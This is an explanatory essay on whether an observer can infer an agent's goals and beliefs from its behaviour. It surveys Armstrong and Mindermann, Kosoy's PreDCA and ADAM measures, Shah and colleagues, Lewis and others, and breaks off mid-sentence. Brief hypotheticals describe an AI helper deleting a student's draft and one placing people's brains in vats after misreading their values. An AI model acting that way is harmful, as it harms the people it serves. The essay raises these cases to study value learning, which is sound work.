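The same behavior can fit two opposite goals without the agent being brilliant at getting what it hates. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house and must either call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her reward functions in the two explanations are exact opposites for this hand, but she plays sensibly in both.

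We could distinguish the stories by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest reading her algorithm. If it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above a half, she wants money. If it estimates those chances from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below a half, she wants Bob. This works only if the algorithm's variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain have no names.

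### Is the sensible explanation really longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems about the empty and reversed explanations hold for any language that is reasonable in their sense. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation of a human is longer than the empty ones. By "sensible" they mean in agreement with human judgements about rationality. They don't define this formally, since a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

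They first argue that the sensible explanation must include a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A planner must specify not only that irrelevant numbers sway people, but how much, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Much of this detail also seems to depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A verdict on someone's rationality may therefore contain information about the judge that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple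 way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

Critics have replied that these arguments show only that the sensible explanation is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, so every program that reproduces it must be long. If wants and flawed reasoning produce that behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to generate it. The empty explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would need that same description plus extra code to disguise it.

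The strongest answer relies on how much information an explanation contains about a person's mistakes. A sensible explanation lets the observer calculate how far each of the person's actions falls short of the best one. This calculation is trivial under the empty explanations, because they treat either none of the actions as mistakes or all of them. The sensible explanation must therefore contain enough information to generate both the behaviour and a long list of mistakes. If no short program can extract that list from the behaviour, the sensible explanation has to be longer than the empty ones.

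Nobody has found such a program, but this is weak evidence, because nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either. One reviewer of the draft called the assumption strong and unjustified, but found the authors' later explanation convincing. Another complained that the draft contained strong claims about people but no experiments involving them.

The conjecture would be more plausible if brains didn't separate wants from reasoning. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might then have dozens of parts, none of them labelled as a goal. Any sensible division into planner and reward would need extra bits to specify the boundary between them.

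### Agents with simpler planners

The conjecture is about humans, and most of the arguments for it don't apply to the rover. A route finder and a target cell explain everything the rover does, without any biases. This explanation is probably among the shortest, and the empty explanations may well be longer because of the code that hides the goal. The observer would still have to choose between a rover that seeks the centre and one that is perfectly incompetent at avoiding it. Assuming that the rover is better than chance at achieving its goal would settle this.

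If the agent is a person, ruling out the known bad explanations by hand wouldn't be enough, because others would take their place. For example, an explanation could use the planner that ignores rewards in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

A modern AI system may be closer to the human case. "It wants to win at Go" is a short and useful description of AlphaGo's network. But a decomposition must reproduce the policy exactly, so the planner would also have to specify every mistake the network makes. The shortest way to do this may be to copy the whole network. If so, the explanation "it does what this network does and wants nothing" could be as short as any other. This is an inference from the theorems, and it would fail if somebody found a compact planner inside the network.

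Armstrong and Mindermann use human judgement to decide which explanations are sensible. People have developed that judgement by dealing with one another, so the explorer has no such standard for an alien. If the alien's planner and reward function are separate parts, as they are in the rover, she could look for the boundary between them. Otherwise, it isn't clear what would make one way of dividing the alien into planner and reward function correct.

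### Same predictions, different advice

Another objection is that the argument would also make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people would accept. Physicists explain the universe by a set of laws and some starting conditions. It could also be explained by an initial void and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. A program could calculate that list from the true laws and starting conditions, and it would be only slightly longer than they are.

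In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong argues that choosing between theories that make the same predictions matters more for preferences than for physics. He imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity requires. No observation could change the odds between this theory and Einstein's, but the choice makes no practical difference because an engineer would get the same predictions from both. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict exactly the same behaviour, yet an AI system that set out to satisfy those preferences would do very different things depending on which account it used.

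Another reader gave the example of a man who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. On one account, he would prefer to drink less coffee but can't wake up without it, so a helper should help him cut down. On another, his mistake is avoiding heroin, since he would be happy and want more if he tried it. Each account fits everything he does once we add a suitable theory of his mistakes.

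Dennett's intentional stance is a way to predict behaviour, so an account succeeds if it predicts well. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong describes a different stance, which people adopt to find out what someone prefers so that they can satisfy those preferences.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a similar point in 2015 in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

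Christiano was interested in AI systems that make better decisions than the people they learn from. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a system imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better, the system needs a theory of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this theory "the main affair" and thinks it would probably be no easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Standard machine learning doesn't help, because it rewards accuracy, and a model can predict a decision accurately without separating its good part from its bad part. He allows that simple theories of error are good enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

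### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, because their theorems apply to people as much as to machines. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. An observer who lacks them can't acquire them by watching for longer.

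One critic thinks people learn what wanting is the way they learn other loose concepts. A new factory worker follows a colleague who now and then announces that the big machine is "flooping" and hits it. After enough of these episodes, the newcomer can recognise flooping, except in some borderline cases, without having heard a definition. Aliens with a good model of human behaviour could likewise learn from examples labelled "wants to take a walk" or "wants to be accepted". They wouldn't need to assume that humans have a planner and a reward function.

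This account of how the concept could spread seems right, and it doesn't contradict the theorems. The colleague had to know what flooping was before she could point it out. Whoever labels the examples of wanting makes the same kind of judgement, so the labels already contain the normative assumptions. The explorer can't use this method on her machine, because nobody has labelled any examples of what it wants. She could apply the human concept to it, but only by assuming that the concept fits.

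### Learning an agent's biases from data

Even if observation can't supply every assumption, a few weak assumptions might be enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, tests whether a program can learn how an agent plans instead of being told. To show the danger of guessing, it describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who blamed this on a weakness for immediate pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an AI system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

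Shah and colleagues assume that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. They also assume either that the observer knows what the agent wants in some environments or that the agent is close to perfect.

They generated 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty, and simulated six planners. One was perfect and one was short-sighted. Two were drawn to small rewards nearby, but only one predicted this and took a detour to avoid them. Of the last two, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it and the other was underconfident. Each planner also had a version that made random errors.

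They modelled the planner as a neural network that takes a map and its rewards and outputs a policy. When they knew the rewards on 7,000 grids, they trained the network to imitate the agent on those grids, then kept it fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the agent's behaviour on 1,000 other grids. When they knew none of the rewards, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

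The table shows the percentage of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over the simulated agents.

| Method | Agents without random errors | Agents with random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learn both, starting from a perfect planner | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Assume noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
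| Assume a perfect planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Learn both, with no starting assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Learning the planner was the better choice for an observer who didn't know what kind of agent she faced. But much of this advantage came from coping with random errors. For agents that made no random errors, learning did no better than assuming perfection, even though most of these agents were biased. The clearest sign that the network had learned a bias came from the agent that took detours to avoid temptation and also made random errors. With this agent, learning from known rewards scored 98.8 per cent, while the better of the two fixed assumptions scored 74.5 per cent.

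When the researchers replaced the network with an exact calculation, they recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward from the perfect agent, compared with 86 to 89 per cent for the learned planners. They concluded that the loss from using a network was far greater than the benefit of learning biases. That depends on the agent, though, because the exact calculation scored only 8.7 per cent when the otherwise perfect agent made random errors.

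The bottom row of the table is what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems lead us to expect. When the program started with no assumption about competence, the rewards it inferred revealed almost nothing about what the agent wanted. But in new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect agent's moves, more than any other method. The exact calculation gave the best account of what this agent wanted but predicted the fewest of its moves, 25.7 per cent, partly because several moves are often equally good.

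These were simple simulations, and Shah and colleagues expected better networks to improve the results, but the assumptions would still be needed. Economists also use known rewards where they can. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions tennis players. We can assume they want to win the game when they serve, which makes it easier to infer what they believe about their chances. The explorer has no comparable case in which she already knows her machine's goal.

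Other researchers specify the agent's limitations in advance. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), model an agent that plans a little, acts and then plans again. This agent can run into trouble that a longer search would have revealed, so their program can infer its goal even from a plan that fails.

A bias can even help the observer infer a person's goal, if she understands the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and two rewards of unknown size. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one the person prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist, since someone who wanted to fall into the hole might take the same path.

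## Can a better measure of simplicity exclude the empty answers?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems count the bits for the planner and the reward function together. An empty explanation can put all the information about the rover into the planner, or all of it into the rewards, and the total hardly changes. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, counts only the bits in the goal and weighs them against how well the agent achieves it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) argues that behaviour alone can show what an agent wants, contrary to what Armstrong and Mindermann had argued.

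Her formula belongs to PreDCA, a plan for an AI system that would work out who built it and then pursue that person's goals. It gives each utility function U a probability:

P(U) ∝ 2^−K(U) ÷ P(a random policy does at least as well as the agent, judged by U)

Each extra bit in the shortest description of U halves its probability. The probability rises again if few policies would serve U as well as the agent does. Taking logarithms turns this into a score in bits:

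score(U) = log₂(1 ÷ P(a random policy does at least as well)) − K(U)

The first term is Yudkowsky's optimisation power, applied to policies instead of outcomes. Kosoy pointed out this connection when she defined a closely related measure. The second term deals with the difficulty Yudkowsky raised, since a goal invented after the fact usually takes many bits to state.

### Scoring the rover

To use the formula, the observer must define a random policy. The simplest is one where the rover picks each move at random. Ten random moves from a corner rarely end at the centre, so getting there once again counts for 12.0 bits. Four runs, one from each corner, give a total of 48.1 bits. Naming the centre takes 6.9 bits, which leaves 41.2, the same saving as in the explorer's message to her colleague.

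The table compares this with four other goals. It leaves out fixed costs, such as the words "it wants to reach".

| Goal | Bits gained | Bits to state it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the centre | 48.1 | 6.9 | 41.2 |
| Make exactly the 40 moves it made | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid the centre | 0 | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| Avoid making those 40 moves | 0 | 80 | −80 |

If the rover wanted nothing, every policy would satisfy it equally, so its behaviour earns no credit. If it wanted to avoid the centre, it has done as badly as possible, so every random policy does at least as well. The goal of making exactly those moves is very hard to achieve by chance, but its description is long enough to cancel the credit it earns.

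This is how the formula gets around the theorem about empty explanations. Those explanations can be almost as short as the shortest one, but the formula gives them a score of about zero, within a constant that depends on the programming language. The sensible goal can score much higher.

### Mistakes that look like goals

Suppose the rover reaches the centre on three runs, but on the fourth its motor fails and it never leaves its corner. A random policy does as well only if it reaches the centre on at least three of four runs. The goal "reach the centre" therefore gains 34.1 bits and scores 27.1.

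An observer could instead say that the rover wanted the centre on three runs and the corner on the other. Describing this goal takes 15.8 bits, because she has to name two cells and say which run was the exception. It gains 39.2 bits, only slightly more than the three successful runs give alone, since one random sequence in nine ends in the starting corner anyway. The score is 23.4, lower than the simpler goal's, so the observer treats the fourth run as a failure.

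But if the steering jams instead, the rover may drive straight along a wall to the next corner. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten moves ends there. The detailed goal now scores 40.2, while "reach the centre" still scores 27.1, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the rover's goal that time was a different cell. Driving straight is easy for a machine with jammed steering, and it looks like an achievement only because she compared the rover with a machine that picks every move at random.

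### Can copying the behaviour win?

A reader of a summary of PreDCA raised a more general version of this problem. If a person makes enough choices, the highest-scoring goal might be "act exactly as this brain would". Each further choice raises that goal's score, because a random policy becomes less likely to match them all, while the complexity penalty stays fixed because the description of the brain doesn't get longer.

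Another reader thought that a copying goal would win even if nobody could describe the brain compactly. They argued that, with N possible actions, specifying one more action adds one bit to the goal but makes a chance match N times less likely. If so, the score would grow without limit for any N greater than two.

This arithmetic is wrong because naming one of N equally likely actions takes log₂ N bits, not one bit. Matching that action by chance also counts for log₂ N bits. The rover has four moves, so each one takes 2 bits to name and adds 2 bits for the match, which means copying the record gives no net gain, however long the record is.

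The first reader's objection still holds, because many records can be compressed. Suppose the rover always makes its horizontal moves before its vertical ones. "Go to the centre, horizontal moves first" specifies all 40 moves in about 8 bits. It gains 80 bits and scores 72, compared with 41.2 for reaching the centre, and each further run widens the gap by 8 bits. The observer would conclude that the rover cares about the order of its moves, when this may just be how its route finder works. Her formula doesn't represent the planner's habits separately, so it treats this one as part of the goal.

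### A simplicity prior over policies

The reply to the objection was that the formula should draw policies from a simplicity prior instead of picking moves at random. Under this prior, a policy's probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. Driving straight is then a fairly likely policy, so the rover gets little credit for it.

Suppose a program for finding a route to any given cell takes 50 bits, including a rule to make horizontal moves first. Adding the target brings the rover's whole policy to about 57 bits. A random policy copies the rover exactly with probability about 2^−57, so the copying goal gains about 57 bits. But stating that goal requires stating the policy, which also takes about 57 bits, so the score is about zero again.

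Unless a much shorter program reaches the centre from every corner, the goal "reach the centre" also gains about 57 bits. Stating it takes only 7 bits, so it scores 50. The simplicity prior removes the advantage that copying had under random moves.

It has also changed the source of the score, which is now the 50-bit length of the route finder. That length stays the same whether the observer watches four runs or a thousand. Orseau and colleagues encountered the same limit when they compared agents with devices. If switching to another reasonable programming language could change the figures by 50 bits, the observer would learn very little from the rover's score.

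### Goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's other measure makes this margin explicit. Suppose an agent has a goal U and some beliefs about its environment. The agent has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if every policy that would do at least as well, judged by that goal and those beliefs, satisfies:

complexity of the policy ≥ complexity of U + complexity of the beliefs + g

To score an unknown agent, the observer looks for the goal and beliefs that give the largest g. This means finding something that is short to state but that only a much more complicated policy could achieve.

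She has to penalize complexity in beliefs as well as goals, because beliefs can be just as contrived. Otherwise she could say that the rover wants to reach the top left corner but is convinced that every route except the one it took leads to disaster. Kosoy measures the complexity of a set of beliefs by how far they depart from a standard simplicity prior.

One critic doubted that the margin could ever be large. A short piece of extra code can turn any policy into its own reward function, so whatever shortens the reward function should shorten the policy too. Kosoy answered that this is true only of the contrived reward function built this way, which scores about zero because it is as complicated as the policy. Other reward functions can be much simpler than the policies that achieve them, and for an intelligent agent the measure selects one of these.

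### The trouble with an ideal planner

Kosoy had first worried that this would fail if complexity meant only the length of the shortest program. "The best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is a complete description of a policy. That description is only a fixed number of bits longer than the goal and beliefs, so g could not be large.

She later decided she had been wrong about this. The description is short, but it may not be a program that anyone can run. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI's policy has no program and its goal-directed intelligence is infinite.

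This fixes the definition for AIXI but not for agents that a computer could run. One reader pointed out that a short program could approximate AIXI for an enormous number of steps. The program would have to include the number, but some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of a googol, can be written in one line. The resulting agent would pursue its goal almost perfectly and would still seem to have a very low score. The reader didn't claim to have a proof, but Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said it was why she expected the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model.

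Her more realistic version is the program's length, plus a weight times the logarithm of its running time, plus another weight times the memory it uses. It counts work done in advance, such as training, separately from work done while acting. Because of the logarithm, a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much to the total as writing those n bits into the program.

Suppose the explorer's machine opens a safe at the first attempt. The safe has a 40-bit combination, and she can check a combination quickly but knows no way to find the right one except trying them all. If the measure counts only length, the program "search for the combination that passes the check, then enter it" is barely longer than the goal. If the measure also adds one bit for each doubling of running time, the search adds about 40 bits. A program that already contains the combination avoids the search but is 40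 bits longer. Either way, the program that opens the safe is about 40 bits more complex than the goal.

An agent therefore reveals its goal best when the goal is easy to state and hard to achieve. Winning at Go is one such goal, since the rules are short but a strong player needs either a vast search or a large network. But a simple route finder can reach the centre of an open grid with little computation, so the margin for the rover would be small.

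### Does the formula assume what it needs to prove?

The score goes up when the agent succeeds, so the observer has assumed that the agent is competent at getting what it wants. This assumption rules out the reversed goal. The observer doesn't need to know exactly how the agent plans, but she must treat success at a goal as evidence that the agent has that goal.

Usually this is harmless. Losing every chess game to a strong opponent is poor evidence of wanting to lose, and the goal of losing gets almost no credit because a random player would lose too. But suppose someone gets all twenty questions wrong on a true-or-false test. A random guesser would do this about once in a million tests, so the goal of failing gains 20 bits and the goal of passing gains none, even though the person may have wanted to pass and mixed up the "true" and "false" boxes.

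MacDermott and colleagues' measure would score passing and failing equally in this case, because it treats consistent failure like consistent success. Kosoy's formula favours whatever the agent achieves.

The assumption that an agent's success is evidence of what it wants is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. No observation can establish it, because a goal and its reverse can fit the same behaviour. An observer might still have good reasons to expect competence, for instance because somebody built the agent for a purpose and would have discarded a model that did the opposite. But then she is relying on her beliefs about what the builder wanted and how competent the builder was.

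Two researchers who adapted PreDCA accepted something close to this. When a reader asked whether their method ran into Armstrong's result, they answered that it avoids the problem by favouring explanations in which the agent is more intelligent. They compared this preference with the assumptions Shah and colleagues made when trying to learn an agent's biases from data.

They also noticed that the formula may favour intelligence too much. Each extra bit of competence doubles the probability of a goal, however competent the agent already seems. People are capable but make mistakes, so the researchers suggested that the probability should rise quickly with competence and then fall after a certain point. The formula also gives one bit of competence the same weight as one bit of simplicity, which might not be the right balance. They proposed finding the right balance by testing the method on simple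 agents whose goals are known. That would help with agents that resemble the test cases, but the explorer couldn't be sure that her machine does.

Kosoy defends treating people as agents by arguing that the question of what an AI system should do for them is already normative. Someone who asks whether a system is safe or good is assuming that people have more or less definite values. She compares these values to the Sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun. This is a reasonable defence when people are deciding what to build for themselves. It is weaker for an alien machine, because the explorer can't assume that the machine has values. The explorer would first have to find that some simple goal gave the machine a high score.

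### Biases and proxies

Even a competent agent may have consistent faults. If a badly adjusted sensor makes the rover always stop one cell east of the centre, that cell fits the behaviour better than the centre does. Both cells take 6.9 bits to name, so the formula would give the wrong one the higher score. Random errors are less of a problem, since the observer would have to list them one by one to include them in the goal.

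Kosoy thinks that most irrational behaviour comes from limited computing power, limited information or noise. She points out that people tend to change their behaviour when they learn that it is irrational, which suggests that the irrational behaviour never reflected what they wanted. But Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, worries that human biases may be too numerous and systematic for even a very capable framework to separate from values, and that mistaking some of these quirks for values could have awful consequences.

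Another reader objected that the formula could favour a crude version of what people want. Suppose one utility function measures happiness by certain chemicals in the brain, while another measures happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser, and assigns no value to keeping everybody's brain in a vat. An ordinary person's behaviour serves both about equally well, so both gain about the same number of bits. The chemical version is probably easier to state. If it is 100 bits shorter, it is 2^100 times more probable under the formula, and an AI system that acted on it might put everybody's brain in a vat.

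Kosoy's plan partly addresses this by evaluating a person's whole policy rather than a list of past actions. If the person would refuse to enter the vat, that refusal is part of the policy even if nobody ever makes the offer, so it should count against the chemical version. But the formula averages how well the policy does across possible situations, and a refusal in a very unlikely one might change that average too little to make up for 100 bits. Evaluating the whole policy also wouldn't help if the person would accept the vat now but refuse after more thought.

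### Can anyone calculate the score?

The ideal score depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly. When a newcomer asked how an AI system could use it, the answer was that the system would make increasingly well-informed guesses, much as a mathematician can judge that a statement is probably true without proving it. The researchers who adapted PreDCA ran a version, but only with very small sets of possible goals, policies and environments. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has working algorithms for small problems, partly because the observer chooses in advance which goals to consider.

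Limiting the list of goals would make Kosoy's formula practical too. The explorer could score every cell on the rover's grid in a moment. But she could find only goals on the list, and with an alien machine she may not know what to include.

### How much does the best score settle?

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls the latest form of the measure ADAM, short for Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. Changing the programming language changes an agent's ADAM score by at most a constant, and a computable agent's score can't be much higher than the length of its shortest program. Kosoy therefore suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the agent's description that contribute to its agency.

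Even if the score is reliable, the inferred goal may not be, because several utility functions may score nearly as well as the best one, and a different language could rank them differently. Kosoy writes that "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock", but she expects the inferred goal to become more stable as the agent becomes more intelligent.

Kosoy hasn't shown that there is only one answer, even for a perfect agent. A small change in a reward that the agent receives only a few times may not affect its best policy, in which case no observer could detect the change. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI would follow the same policy for two utility functions, then those functions must agree locally, apart from their scale and zero point. She later marked the conjecture as false in that form, though she thinks another version might be true. In a later review of the article,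 she listed progress on several other parts of her programme but none on this one.

When a critic objected that two goals can lead to the same best policy, Kosoy replied that an observer who wants to help doesn't always need to know which is right. If the agent acts perfectly, the observer can copy it. But such an agent doesn't need much help, and one that makes mistakes could benefit more. The observer can infer that agent's goal only approximately, and Kosoy accepts that errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. She suggests giving the helper an advantage, such as a faster computer, which would let it plan better than the agent, although the inferred goal might still be slightly wrong.

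## What if the agent's beliefs or concepts differ from ours?

Kosoy penalises complicated beliefs because an observer could otherwise explain any behaviour by inventing them. But even when an agent's beliefs are simple, its behaviour may not show what it wants. Suppose the rover starts at the left edge, in the same row as the centre. The shortest route to the centre is five moves to the right, but the rover goes round an empty cell on the way and takes seven. It may dislike that cell, or it may think the cell is blocked.

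Suppose each move costs the rover 1, and it can find out whether the cell is blocked only by trying to enter it. Let p be the probability it assigns to the cell being blocked, and c the cost to it of being in a cell it dislikes. Going round adds 2 to the cost of the trip. Trying to drive through adds c if the cell is open and 3 if it is blocked, because the rover wastes a move and still has to go round. So it will go round straight away if:

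3p + (1 − p)c > 2

To choose the detour, a rover that is certain the cell is open must dislike it by more than 2, while a rover that doesn't dislike the cell must think it more than two-thirds likely to be blocked. If the rover thinks the chances are even, a dislike of just over 1 is enough. The route is the same in every case, but someone who wanted to help would tell the rover that mistakenly expects a blocked cell that it is open, and would let the rover that only dislikes the cell take the detour.

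To tell whether a rover dislikes a cell or wrongly believes it is blocked, the observer can get the rover to drive through the cell once and then watch its next trip. If the observer builds walls that add ten moves to the detour, a rover with a mild dislike will drive through the cell, but so will one that is 80 per cent sure the cell is blocked, so this trip alone doesn't separate the two explanations. Either rover now knows that the cell is open, so the observer can remove the walls and release it again. A rover that had a false belief should go straight across, while one that dislikes the cell should return to the short detour. This assumes that the rover remembers the trip and doesn't think the obstacle comes and goes.

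### Radical interpretation

Philosophers call the general problem of working out from scratch what someone believes, wants and means radical interpretation. Donald Davidson proposed a principle of charity, under which the interpreter looks for a theory that makes the person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, down to the charges on his particles, but nothing about his mind. Lewis isn't suggesting a practical method. He wants to know how far the physical facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means, and he proposes six constraints on the answer:

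| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our standards |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to speak truly, and expect this of one another |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
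| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or ours |

Four of these principles concern language, so an observer of a silent machine can use only charity and rationalization. Rationalization requires that Karl's action have the highest expected utility, given the beliefs and desires we attribute to him. Both explanations of the rover's detour meet this requirement, so the observer has to use charity to choose between them.

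Lewis prefers to assume that Karl has roughly our way of learning from evidence and our basic values, and then work out what he would believe after the life he has had. This is less crude than giving Karl our own beliefs, because it lets him make the mistakes we would have made in his place. If the rover hit an obstacle in that cell last week, a charitable interpreter would say it thinks the cell is blocked, but if its camera has shown the cell to be open every day, she would say it dislikes the cell. To choose between these explanations, she needs to know what the rover has seen.

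Lewis accepts that some things may remain undetermined. Different rules of grammar can give the same meanings to whole sentences. There may also be no interpretation that satisfies every constraint perfectly, only several reasonable compromises, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to accept that two different accounts of Karl's beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If somebody proved they could, he would conclude we hadn't yet found all the constraints. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an opposing view, which began with W. V. Quine, that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine someone's meanings and beliefs.

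Lewis calls his position a credo and doesn't argue for it. It is more plausible than it may seem, because his physical facts include what Karl would do in situations that never arise, so they would include the result of the rover experiment even if nobody ran it. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer also knows what the agent would do in every situation, but many explanations still fit. Lewis avoids most of those by requiring Karl to be rational, which excludes a planner that always does the opposite of what it wants.

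Lewis takes this requirement from common sense about people. He says such principles help to define belief and desire, and experience confirms that nearly every human being fits them. We have no similar experience of alien machines. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) added that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl isn't the only one of his kind. The explorer's machine may be the only one of its kind.

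### Inferring beliefs and desires together

People make these inferences about one another all the time. To study how, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed 16 participants animations of a hungry student. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. From his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

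Participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. His favourite truck never appears in the animation, so an observer who looked for his goal only among the things present would have missed it.

Baker and colleagues wrote a program that makes the same inference using Bayes' rule. It considers many combinations of what the student initially believes about the far spot and how much he values each truck. For each combination, it computes what he would see along the way, how he would revise his beliefs, and how likely he would then be to take each step. It assumes that he slightly prefers to walk less and that he is noisily rational.

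The researchers compared the program with three simpler ones. The first assumed that the student already knew where every truck was, much as Baker and colleagues had assumed about the aliens in their 2009 mazes. The second assumed that he did not mind how far he walked. The third left out his mental states and used only cues from his movements, such as whether he was moving towards a truck.

In the main experiment, participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In another experiment, they knew which food he preferred but couldn't see the food carts, and had to infer the carts' locations from his search. The table shows the correlation between each program's answers and the participants' average answers.

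| Program | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the program worse at inferring desires. The movement cues predicted beliefs almost as well as the full program, but were worse at everything else. The researchers also had to fit a separate set of weights to the cues for each experiment.

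As in the 2009 experiments, the correlations measure agreement with people, not accuracy. The researchers excluded five other scenarios because the student's behaviour in them wasn't consistent with rationality. The program also had information that the explorer lacks, namely that the student could see in straight lines but not through buildings, and that he wanted one of three kinds of lunch. An observer who doesn't know what an agent can perceive can't work out when its beliefs should change.

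### Predicting an agent with unknown beliefs

Bellot and colleagues calculate how much an observer can predict if she knows an agent's goal but not all its beliefs. They assume that the agent has a model of causes and effects and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume what they call grounding, which means that the model is right about what each action does in the agent's usual surroundings. The observer knows the results of these actions too, including how much utility each gave the agent.

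Their medical AI shows how little this can settle. Two in five of its usual patients already have the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Treatment A cures half of these patients, and treatment B cures all of them. The drug now gives everyone that blood pressure, and the AI's past experience doesn't determine how many of the other three in five it expects each treatment to cure. It may therefore expect A to cure anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of all patients, and B anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent.

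The observer could rule out A only if B's lowest possible success rate were above A's highest. If z is the new blood pressure, the difference between them is:

P(z and cured | B) + P(z and not cured | A) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

The same calculation for ruling out B gives −0.8, so the AI might choose either A or B. Suppose instead that nine in ten of the usual patients already had this blood pressure, with the same cure rates among them. The difference would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A.

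Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the AI's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the −0.4 becomes −0.55. If the AI learns that something will change patients' blood pressure but nobody knows how, the figure becomes −1, the lowest possible, whatever the AI did in the past. It is also −1 if the observer doesn't know how the AI's real goal relates to the cures she recorded, but −0.64 if she can assume that the AI counts at least 90 per cent of them as successes. Even an observer who knows the AI's goal can't infer all its beliefs from behaviour alone. She can't tell, for example, whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group.

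### Using a known goal to find beliefs

An observer can learn more if she can set the agent's goals herself. In inverse reinforcement learning, she infers a goal from a policy and a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead infers the model of the world from a policy and a set of goals.

An experimenter can estimate what an agent expects to happen by making it choose between two targets that can't both be met. Suppose a rover's wheels sometimes slip. The experimenter could tell it to choose between slipping on at most three of its next ten moves and slipping on more than three. If it chooses "at most three", it probably expects to slip on fewer than about a third of its moves. She can then change the number until the rover's choice switches, which gives her an estimate of how often it expects to slip.

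Richens and colleagues prove how accurate such estimates must be. Let p be the true probability of some result of an action, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. Then:

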